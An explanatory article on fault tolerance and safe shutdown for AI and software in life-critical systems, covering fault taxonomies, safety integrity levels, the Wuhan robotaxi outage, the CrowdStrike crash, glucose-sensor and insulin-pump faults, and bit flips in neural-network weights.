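# Fault tolerance and safe shutdown for AI in life-critical systems

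## Faults, failures and safe states

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep doing its job when part of it has gone wrong. Safe shutdown is its ability to stop without hurting anyone when it can no longer do that job. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the railways have spent decades learning to build both into their machines. Learned models now steer cars, adjust insulin doses and advise the operators of industrial plants, and the people who build these systems have inherited methods developed for relays, chips and hand-written code.

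Some of today's worries about AI in safety systems were raised earlier about software. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that the logic of safety shutdown systems ran on electromechanical relays before the 1980s, and that many engineers doubted whether programmable controllers could replace them. Software was less transparent and harder to verify, and a fault in it could stay hidden for long periods until a particular operating condition triggered it. There was no agreed answer until 1998, when the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. The car, railway and process industries have since based their own standards on it.

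### From a blocked camera to a collision

The basic vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which distinguishes three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a defect or disturbance. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is wrong behaviour that someone outside the system can observe.

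When mud splashes onto the forward camera of an automated car, the mud is a fault. It matters only because the car already has a weakness, such as having no way to clean the lens and no second sensor with the same view. The fault is dormant while the car is parked. It becomes active on the road, when the perception software processes a smeared image and its list of nearby objects omits a lorry standing in the lane. That omission is the error. It is not yet visible from outside the system and may have no effect, because the next image may show the lorry through a gap in the mud, or the car may turn off before reaching it. If the omission persists, the car holds its speed when it should brake, which is the failure. Harm follows if nobody else brakes in time.

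The same chain occurs inside the car at a smaller scale. The camera has failed because it delivers a useless picture. That failure is a fault for the perception software, and when the software then fails to report the lorry, its failure is a fault for the route planner. Whether an engineer calls an event a fault or a failure therefore depends on where they draw the boundary of the system. Engineers can add a defence at any link in the chain.

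*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarizes an investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, into crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and needs a supervising driver. The investigators counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes they reviewed, glare or airborne obscurants such as dust had degraded the cameras, and the system either did not detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The regulator is now conducting a deeper engineering analysis, so the defect remains an allegation.

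### Three sources of trouble

Low sun shining into a car's camera doesn't break any part of the car. Glare is therefore a different problem from a cracked circuit board, even if both cause the car to fail to detect a lorry.

Wear, heat and radiation cause random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint or a bit in memory flipped by a cosmic ray. These faults mostly affect one copy of a part at a time, so engineers can count them, publish failure rates and fit a spare. Two identical computers side by side are a good defence because both are unlikely to fail at the same time.

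A design fault is present in every copy from the day it ships, so an identical spare may be useless because both computers make the same mistake when given the same input. Chip makers publish lists of design faults in their processors and keep finding new ones for as long as the processors are in use. Many of the faults left in large software are elusive, meaning they appear only under an intricate combination of internal state and outside requests. Avižienis and colleagues note that identical channels can often recover from an elusive fault by returning to an earlier state and trying again. A fault that reappears every time requires separately designed channels. If the alleged weakness in Tesla's visibility detection is real, it is a design fault. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

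A model can also give a wrong answer when the hardware works and the code runs as written. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Gaps in the training data, wrong labels and the tendency of learning methods to favour common cases over rare ones all cause such mistakes. Inputs unlike the training data often trigger them. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities. The National Academies describe it as a complement to the older methods, which focus on failures.

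A wrong model is arguably a kind of design fault, since the flaw enters during development and every copy carries it. A spare copy of a network does not help, because it will miss the same lorry as the original. But a wrong model differs from other design faults when someone tries to find the flaw before it hurts anybody.

A conventional design fault is a departure from a written specification. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the specification requires software to trip (shut down) a reactor on high pressure. Engineers can break this requirement down into a named pressure sensor, an input channel, a logic rule and a command to a named valve, then check each piece of the program against the corresponding part. An equivalent specification for a neural network that finds cars in images is much harder to write, and the National Academies find no clear way to state in terms of pixels that a picture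 contains a car. Training data takes the place of the specification, and it is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of image and laser-sensor reading. Between the training examples, safety depends on the assumption that the network is smooth, meaning that an input between two known ones should get an answer between theirs. Some learning methods satisfy this assumption poorly.

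Because people can tell whether a picture contains a car, engineers can still estimate how often a model errs by testing it on labelled pictures. The requirement on the whole vehicle, that it shall not drive into things, is also still easy to state. But engineers lack a complete specification against which to check the model itself. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on software with machine-learned parts, concludes that builders should treat every learned model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the system to keep its mistakes from causing accidents. It is hard to see a better starting point when the model has no complete specification.

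### Safe states

The same chapter borrows a non-software example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it bursts, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve that lets gas out early does more for safety, even on a tank with thinner walls. The valve returns the tank to a safe state, which *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines as a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk".

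A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when something in it fails. The classic example is the railway signal. In the traditional design, an electric current holds up a relay, and the signal can show green only while the relay is up. If a wire breaks or the power goes out, the relay drops under its own weight, the signal turns red and trains stop, which is the safe state. But this design is fail-safe only for some faults. A stray current that held the relay up would leave the signal green. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose definition Stolte and colleagues discuss, therefore calls a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation.

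An aircraft at cruising height may be hours from its safe state, which is on the ground. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, so switching the computers off could cause a crash. The flight controls therefore have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep performing their essential function after a failure. Definitions differ on how much performance must remain. Stolte and colleagues reserve the term for systems that lose no performance and call those that keep working at a reduced level fail-degraded, while Hermann Kopetz, a specialist in real-time systems whom they cite, requires only a minimal level of service.

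Cars fall between trains and aircraft. A car can stop in seconds, but stopping in the fast lane is much riskier than stopping on the hard shoulder. The industry calls the state an automated car should end up in a "minimal risk condition", but this does not guarantee that the car is in a safe place. Kopetz points out that a safe state is a property of the controlled object, never of the computer, so a driving computer that shuts down cleanly at motorway speed does not make the car safe.

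A component can also respond to a fault differently from the system it belongs to. Stolte and colleagues analyze an electronic steering system in which two motors push the same steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, a mechanism cuts its torque to zero, so motor A on its own is fail-safe. If motor B can supply the full range of torque that the car needs, the steering as a whole keeps its full function and is fail-operational. If motor B is weaker, the car still steers but with less force, and someone has to show that this is enough to drive safely. This analysis covers only the fault in motor A, and a second fault, in motor B, would need its own.

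### Failure rates and integrity levels

The safety target for a function that works continuously, such as steering, is a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as a valve that must close when pressure rises, the target is a maximum probability of failing when needed. IEC 61508 uses the probability for functions needed less than once a year on average, and the hourly rate for those needed more often or continuously. It divides both measures into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest.

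| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | One failure in | Probability of failure per demand (rare use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

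In an example from Lundteigen, a safety function may fail on no more than one demand in 200, a probability of 0.005, which falls in level 2. If the dangerous situation arises once a year, the safety function fails to stop it about once in 200 years. Some industries exclude level 4 because they consider it unrealistic, but many railway signalling functions meet it because the railway has few other systems to reduce the risk.

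The testing interval links the two units. Suppose a waiting valve develops hidden faults at a rate of one per million hours, and a technician tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A fault then goes undetected for half a year on average, and the chance that the valve will not work when it is needed is about 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 0.0044. Testing twice as often halves this probability but does not change how often the valve develops faults.

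The safety target in civil aviation is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Dependability foundations*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, cites 10⁻⁹ as a design target in avionics. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, while a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would reach that total in about 33 years.

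Figures like these suit random hardware faults much better than design faults or wrong models. Lundteigen points out that the calculated rates leave out some types of failure, so each integrity level also sets rules for hardware structure, software methods and tools, which get stricter as the level rises. Failures per hour is also an awkward unit for a learned model. A detector that examines ten images a second and is right about 99.99 per cent of them still errs 3.6 times an hour. Most of those errors may disappear with the next image, but to get down to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the rest of the car would have to make all but one in 360 million of them harmless. The errors are also not independent, because mud that hides a lorry in one image hides it in the next.

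### The time budget

How quickly a system responds to a fault matters as much as how often faults occur. The system must detect the fault, decide what to do and respond before the fault becomes dangerous. Car engineers call the time between the onset of a fault and the moment it becomes dangerous the fault-tolerant time interval.

Suppose the car with the muddy camera is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and its last good image showed 90 metres of clear road. Firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared, takes 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres. That leaves 15 metres, or half a second, to notice the blockage, decide and begin to brake. A driver who needs two seconds to look up and grasp the situation travels 60 metres before touching the pedal. At 20 metres per second, the braking distance falls to 33 metres and the time left to react grows to nearly three seconds.

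In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for each part of this budget: the time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to the driver's alert, and from alert to disengagement. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes or steers in the meantime.

Within that budget the defences have a natural order: detect, mask, degrade, stop, hand over. Detection comes first because the system cannot choose a response to a fault it has not noticed. Better detection alone may not be enough, though. By Tesla's own analysis, an update to its visibility detection might have affected three of the nine crashes. Masking means that something else covers for the faulty part so the service continues unchanged, as when radar tracks a lorry that the camera has lost. In mid-2021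 Tesla began to give up this cover by moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and in its letter the regulator demands everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Avižienis and colleagues note that masking can also conceal a steady loss of spares until none remain. A sound design therefore reports the fault as well as masking it.

If nothing can mask the fault, the car can degrade its operation, for instance by slowing down, which also gives more time to respond. If slowing is not enough, it should stop in a sensible place. Handing over to a person comes last because people need time to take over and have to know that they are expected to. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system could not handle the conditions or that they were responsible for stepping in. Driver-assistance systems still call on the human much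 earlier than this order suggests, because they are designed to have a driver supervising. A car with nobody at the wheel has to slow down and stop by itself.

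## How one malfunction harms many people at once

One robotaxi that brakes to a halt in traffic holds up the drivers behind it and puts its passenger at some risk. If a hundred stop on the same evening, they block the roads that the recovery trucks need, and all their passengers call the same call centre. Older machines seldom failed simultaneously like this. A batch of bad brake hoses may go into thousands of cars, but the hoses wear at different speeds and burst on different days.

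Every car in a robotaxi fleet runs the same software and the same trained model, so they all share the same flaws. A shared flaw causes a mass failure only when something triggers it in many cars at about the same time. In August 2025, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), a driverless taxi in the Chinese city of Chongqing drove past barriers and warning signs and fell into a construction pit, leaving its passenger unharmed. Any other car with that software would presumably have done the same, but only one reached the pit.

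Many cars can fail at once because of an outside event, such as the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco that left dozens of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the street. They can also fail together when a server or data link they all rely on goes down, or when an update puts the same new fault into every car on the same day. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The same problem arises among the backup computers inside a single car.

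### The same average, a different risk

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking down on any given day, independently of the others, the fleet averages 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 breakdowns a day, or one every ten days. A second fleet of 1,000 might have cars that never break down on their own but share a server with the same daily chance of failing. When the server fails, all 1,000 cars stop. This fleet also averages 0.1 stopped cars a day, but the cars all stop together, on average once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

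| Cars stopping on the same day | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Every 10 or 11 days | Once in 27 years |
| At least 2 | Every 7 months | Once in 27 years |
| At least 5 | Once in about 36,000 years | Once in 27 years |
| All 1,000 | Never, in practice | Once in 27 years |

The variance, which measures how widely the daily totals scatter around their average, is about 0.1 for the first fleet and 100 for the second. Both fleets have the same rate of breakdowns per car and per kilometre, the figures that operators like to publish. The early years of operation don't distinguish the fleets well either, because the second has an 83 per cent chance of having no breakdowns in its first five years.

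Real fleets have both faults in individual cars and faults in the server they share, and even a small shared risk can stop every car at once. If a tenth of each car's risk comes from the server, the whole fleet stops on average once in 274 years. If 30 such fleets operate around the world, each with its own server, one of them will stop about every nine years.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, began to stop in traffic lanes in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated expressways with their hazard lights flashing. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports several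 rear-end collisions. The police said nobody was injured.

AP (2026) attributes the count of more than 100 stopped cars to the police. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes it to a traffic officer who said in a video that at least 100 had stopped, and a July column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100. The size of the fleet is also uncertain. The Next Web reports more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, while AP reports "hundreds". If the fleet had about 1,000 cars, about a tenth of it stopped in traffic. It is unclear whether the rest kept driving or were already parked.

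Passengers could open the doors of the stalled robotaxis from inside, but those on the ring roads had traffic passing on both sides. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) describes one of them, a 26-year-old livestreamer who needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place. He was stuck for nearly two hours, as was Lu Guanggu, whom Wang (2026) interviewed for Jiemian News in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. *Baidu driverless taxis break down across Wuhan* (Vit, 2026) gives 30 minutes as the longest time passengers were stuck, which is hard to reconcile with either account.

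Reports also differ on the emergency button. TechNode writes that the buttons failed, and 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger whose calls the system cut off each time. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger who got through in about ten seconds, was told there was a network fault, and left on foot. Perhaps the button worked until too many people pressed it, as would happen if the service were built to handle one breakdown at a time.

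In a preliminary finding, the police blamed a "system failure." Two days after the outage, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the investigators' conclusions. Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed a cause by late July, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. In early September, Baidu still had not explained the outage, according to FintecDaily.

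Most outside explanations hold that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and that their software then stopped them. A recorded message in Lu's car mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian News that a broken link between the cars and the servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at once. His reasoning rules out a fault peculiar to one car, but a driving-software fault shared across the fleet could have had the same effect. Analysts cited by TechNode do not exclude a flaw in the algorithms, and a screen in one car displayed "driving system malfunction". The July column in 凤凰网科技 presents the lost link as fact but names no source. The lost link is a reasonable guess, but so far nobody with access to the logs has publicly confirmed it.

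According to Lu, his car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded, so it could apparently still drive and was waiting for contact with somebody. If that guess is right, the cars did what their designers intended. Stopping on the spot is defensible for a single car that has lost its link on a quiet street, but a hundred cars doing so on a ring road endanger people.

The outage affected companies and cities beyond Wuhan. In April, Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). Without new permits, no company could add robotaxis, start a test project or enter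 another city. The freeze also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, which said their cars were running normally. Officials from three national agencies also told cities with robotaxis to carry out a full safety review. The review ended in late June, and by late July some cities had gradually begun to issue permits again. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

Service took longer to return in Wuhan itself, where Apollo Go stopped taking orders across the city on 1 April. For months its cars stood under covers in car parks. Customers could book rides again in three outer districts at the start of August, though users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that in November local authorities were still describing road tests as preparation for a return to commercial service in batches. Since 18 August,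 Baidu's revised terms of use have required anyone who orders a ride to accept network failures, interrupted communications and power faults as known risks.

In its first-quarter results, published in May, Baidu (2026) reported more than 330 million kilometres of automated driving with "an outstanding safety record". The outage stranded a hundred cars but hurt nobody, so it barely affects a record measured in injuries per kilometre. Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, told the BBC that driverless cars may be safer than human drivers on average and "still go wrong in completely new ways" (quoted in The Next Web).

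### The CrowdStrike update

Engineers can learn more from an outage when its cause is published. CrowdStrike published a detailed analysis after its security software failed on 19 July 2024, though the failure involved ordinary code and no AI.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. One type of rule in these files could refer to 21 items of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. This mismatch, which Avižienis and colleagues would call a dormant fault, had been in the program since February and did no harm because no earlier rule used the twenty-first item. A new rule in the July file did use it, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. The tool that checked files before release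 had passed the file because it was also built to expect 21 items.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty configuration file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than one per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that could not easily work without them. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Hospitals postponed operations, and researchers at the University of California San Diego later found disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks they had been scanning. The airlines and hospitals had little in common except this supplier, and few would have identified its configuration files as a risk to flights or operations.

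### Limiting the spread

CrowdStrike already let customers hold back new versions of the Falcon program itself, but it sent the small files to everyone at once because attackers move quickly. In a staged rollout, the supplier sends a change to a small part of the fleet and watches for trouble before sending it to more. The July file crashed computers within minutes, so a first stage of one machine in a thousand would have exposed the fault after about 8,500 crashes. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for these files too.

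Staged rollouts are much less likely to catch rarer faults. If a new version of a robotaxi's software stops a car once in every 100 days of driving, a week's trial has a 51 per cent chance of revealing the problem with ten cars and a 97 per cent chance with 50. If the fault appears once in 10,000 days of driving, the 50-car trial has only a 3 per cent chance of revealing it. A fault triggered only by a power cut or a lost data link will pass every stage unless one of those happens during the trial. Staging can also reduce safety when the update repairs something dangerous, because the last cars to be updated keep the old defect for longer.

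Rollback, the return to an earlier version, complements a staged rollout, but it requires a machine that still works well enough to go back. Computers that crashed on startup could not reliably download CrowdStrike's correction, and technicians had to repair many by hand. One remedy is to keep two copies of the software on each device. The device installs the new version over the idle copy, restarts with it, and returns to the old copy on its own if the new one fails a self-test. This takes extra storage, and the operator has to keep its servers and maps compatible with the old version. A car should also be parked when it makes the switch.

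Neither measure helps when the server or the link fails. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argues that centralised cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to shutdowns. The remedy is to equip each car to finish its trip, or at least leave the traffic lanes, on its own. China is about to require something similar. The columnist 王's *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (2026) describes the near-final draft of a national standard that allows remote assistance but does not let the driving system depend on it. If communication becomes unstable, the car must stop safely using its own equipment. 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports that the government issued the standard on 30 July and plans to bring it into force on 1 July 2027.

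Cars that can drive without the server need computing power and maps on board, which cost money. They are also harder to halt all at once when an operator discovers a dangerous fault, because they may keep driving without receiving the order. A reasonable compromise is a time limit, after which a car without contact drives to a parking place and waits there.

Operators can also divide the fleet. If they split the 1,000 cars into ten groups of 100, each with its own server, and each server independently has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day, the average remains 0.1 stopped cars a day. But 100 cars now stop about every 2.7 years, instead of 1,000 every 27 years. Whether this is better depends on how quickly crews can rescue the passengers. If 20 crews each need half an hour per car, the last passenger waits 2.5 hours when 100 cars stop and 25 hours when 1,000 do. The average wait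 falls from nearly 13 hours to 1.5 hours.

Dividing the cars among ten servers means maintaining all ten and having small failures more often. The groups must also be independent, because a single fault can still stop every car if all ten servers run the same release, use one telephone network or take their updates at the same hour. The usual rule is therefore to change only one group at a time.

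A limit on how many self-driving cars may stop at once is hard to enforce, because a car with failing brakes has to stop regardless of how many others have stopped. The limit makes sense only for stops that can wait a few minutes, such as those after a car loses its connection to the operator. In those cases, the operator can spread the cars across different parking places and keep them off the ring roads, if each car stored its instructions before losing the connection.

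## Detecting faults in sensors, chips and software

Designers add fault checks all the way from sensor to output, covering each reading as it arrives, the memory that holds it, the arithmetic, and the running program. Most of these checks are older than machine learning and work the same way with or without a learned model.

### Limits on range and rate of change

The simplest check compares each reading with fixed limits. Suppose an insulin system receives a glucose reading every five minutes, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Its software can reject a reading of zero, because no living patient has one. It can also reject a fall from 180 to 60 between two readings, because blood glucose does not drop by 24 mg/dL a minute. Real sensors are noisy, so the software can also flag a dozen identical readings in a row, which probably mean that the sensor or its data link has frozen. Such limits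 catch broken wires, lost data and sudden jumps, but they miss any wrong value that stays in range and changes at a plausible rate.

Tighter limits catch more faults but also raise more false alarms, which can hurt people. The Mobi, an insulin pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care, has a motor that vibrates to alert its wearer. *Insulin Pump Correction*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that the pump's software measures the current through this motor and reports a malfunction if the current is out of range. Some software versions reported a malfunction when the motor was fine, and the pump then stopped delivering insulin, although the motor plays no part in delivery. The software had no AI in it. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025.

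A year later, false blockage alarms caused far more harm in certain Mobi pumps. Each alarm suspends insulin until the wearer responds. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that Tandem had counted 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. Designers need to know what the machine will do when an alarm goes off to choose a sensible alarm limit.

### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors might give falsely low readings. The company traced the problem to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors in the United States came from that line, and roughly half of those had already expired or been used. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's notice, *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.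 This association does not establish that the sensors caused each injury or death. None of the seven deaths Abbott had counted in November occurred in the United States.

This was a manufacturing defect in a sensor, not an AI error, but it matters here because the wrong values looked plausible. If a patient's glucose is 220 mg/dL and the sensor reads 110, the reading is within range. It may also rise and fall at a natural speed, because the sensor still tracks the patient's glucose, only too low. Limits on range or rate of change would then not detect the fault.

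If a glucose sensor reads too low, a wearer who sees 110 may skip an insulin dose they need, and one who sees 60 may eat sugar to treat a low that does not exist. Either decision pushes glucose higher, and prolonged high glucose can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. An algorithm that doses from the same reading gives too little insulin. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) also describes the opposite danger, in which the sensor reads too high, the system gives too much insulin and glucose can fall dangerously low. Unlike the algorithm, a person can compare the reading with their symptoms, and Abbott advised patients to use a blood glucose meter whenever the sensor's reading did not match how they felt.

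### Comparison with a second sensor or a model

The meter works as a second sensor, and software can make the same comparison continuously. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* (Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a patient wears two glucose sensors in different places and the software flags any difference of more than 20 mg/dL. This should catch the false low readings that occur when a sleeping patient lies on one of the sensors. Blauw and colleagues say these readings can last 15 to 30 minutes.

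Two sensors from the same faulty production line might both read low and agree. When two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong. Averaging readings of 110 and 220 gives 165, which is closer than 110 if the true value is 220 but still off by 55. In 2016, Blauw and colleagues found no agreement on whether an automated insulin system needs a second sensor. Their argument for one is that patients may check their blood with a meter only every 12 or even 48 hours, so the system can rely on a bad sensor for a long time. The argument against is that the patient has to wear and maintain another device.

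A model of how the body or machine should behave can sometimes replace an extra sensor. Insulin pumps deliver insulin through an infusion set, a thin tube with a small catheter under the skin. The catheter can come loose or the insulin can leak, and the pump will keep recording doses that the body never absorbs. No sensor measures this failure directly, but it shows up in the glucose trend, which climbs even though the pump has supplied plenty of insulin.

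Howsmon and colleagues designed an alarm to detect this contradiction. Their algorithm compares the average glucose of the past hour with that of the past 24 hours and adds up the excess over time, resetting to zero when the hourly average falls below the daily one. It also estimates from the pump's records how much insulin should be active in the blood. The alarm sounds when the accumulated excess passes a threshold, the estimated insulin is more than 40 per cent above its daily average, and glucose is still rising fast enough.

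| | Data used to tune the algorithm | First validation set | Second validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infusion-set failures | 23 | 15 | 10 |
| Share detected | 71.8% | 73.3% | 71.4% |
| False alarms per day | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Median time to detection | 262 minutes | 210 minutes | 280 minutes |

Real failures are rarer than false alarms, which occur every three or four days. The first validation set covers about 276 patient-days, so it contains roughly 74 false alarms and 11 correct ones. About one alarm in eight would have led the wearer to a failed infusion set. Many of the others were still useful, because the median glucose reading at a false alarm was 292 mg/dL, and most false alarms came soon after meals for which the patient had taken too little insulin.

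The method would not have caught Abbott's defect, because a sensor that always reads 50 mg/dL too low reduces the hourly and daily averages equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

### Error-correcting memory and flipped bits

Once a reading has passed these checks, the computer stores it in memory alongside the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Radiation or electrical noise can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. Error-correcting memory guards against this with extra check bits, each of which records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of mismatched check bits shows which one, and the memory flips it back. If two bits flip, the usual code detects the error but cannot locate it. Three or more flips may go undetected or lead to a wrong correction. According to *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter,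 error correction requires 12 to 25 per cent more memory bandwidth.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines 855 days of records from a computing system with 1,168 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large neural networks. The memory corrected single-bit errors automatically. For double-bit errors, newer recovery features, such as swapping in a spare row of memory or ending the affected program, limited the harm to users' programs 70.6 per cent of the time. In one case these features failed and the errors continued for 17 days, because no monitoring prompted anyone to reset the chip.

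The harm from an uncorrected flip depends on which bit it hits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its size is 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127). A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary, and a fraction of zero.

| Bit that flips | Effect | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | Adds 2⁻²⁴ | 0.50000006 |
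| Highest fraction bit | Multiplies by 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Second-highest exponent bit (1 to 0) | Exponent falls to 62 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit (0 to 1) | Exponent rises to 254 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the input to this weight is 0.2 and the other terms add up to 3, so the correct sum is 3.1. The four damaged weights change the sum to 3.10000001, 3.15, 3.0 and 3.4 × 10³⁷. The network will probably give the same answer in the first three cases, but the last sum is large enough to overwhelm the other values that the later layers receive. If the input is zero, even that flip has no effect.

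Neural networks are vulnerable to bit flips because their weights are small. Any number below 2 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, so a flip there can only make it much larger. In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) flipped single bits in a network that labels each pixel of a road scene and measured how many labels changed. More than 99.9 per cent of the network's parameters were below 2. Flips in the fraction bits caused a negligible number of errors, while a flip in the highest exponent bit changed the labels of 35 per cent of the pixels on average. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) show in *TreeFI* that the stored value matters as well as the bit position, because flipping the same bit can be harmless for one value and destructive for another.

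One defence is to keep each layer's outputs, called activations, within a known range so that a huge number cannot spread. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues compared the usual unbounded activation function with sigmoid and hard sigmoid, which only produce values from 0 to 1.

| | Unbounded | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate after a bit flip | 4.21% | 2.55% | 2.30% |
| Error rate after a flip in the highest exponent bit | 35.45% | 17.85% | 15.02% |
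| Overlap with correct labels, without faults | 94.71% | 93.32% | 92.02% |
| Images per second, after compression | 22.68 | 0.59 | 19.83 |

The ordinary sigmoid is slow because the accelerator chip cannot compute it. Hard sigmoid nearly halves the average damage but lowers accuracy by 2.7 points, with or without a fault. It seems a poor choice for a car whose memory already corrects single-bit errors, but a better one for a small device without such memory. Clipping may not help a network that uses 8-bit integers, as many small devices do. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports no benefit in tests with deliberate bit flips, because the number format already imposed nearly the same bounds.

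### Silent data corruption

Error-correcting memory protects a number only after the chip stores it. If a defective circuit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory will preserve the 7. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error and the program keeps using it.

Meta (2025) reports silent corruption at a rate of about one fault per thousand devices in its data centres, compared with one per million for the older problem of bits flipped by radiation. The usual cause is a defect in the silicon. The defect may cause errors only with certain data, voltages or temperatures, or after months of wear, so a chip can pass every factory test and still go wrong later.

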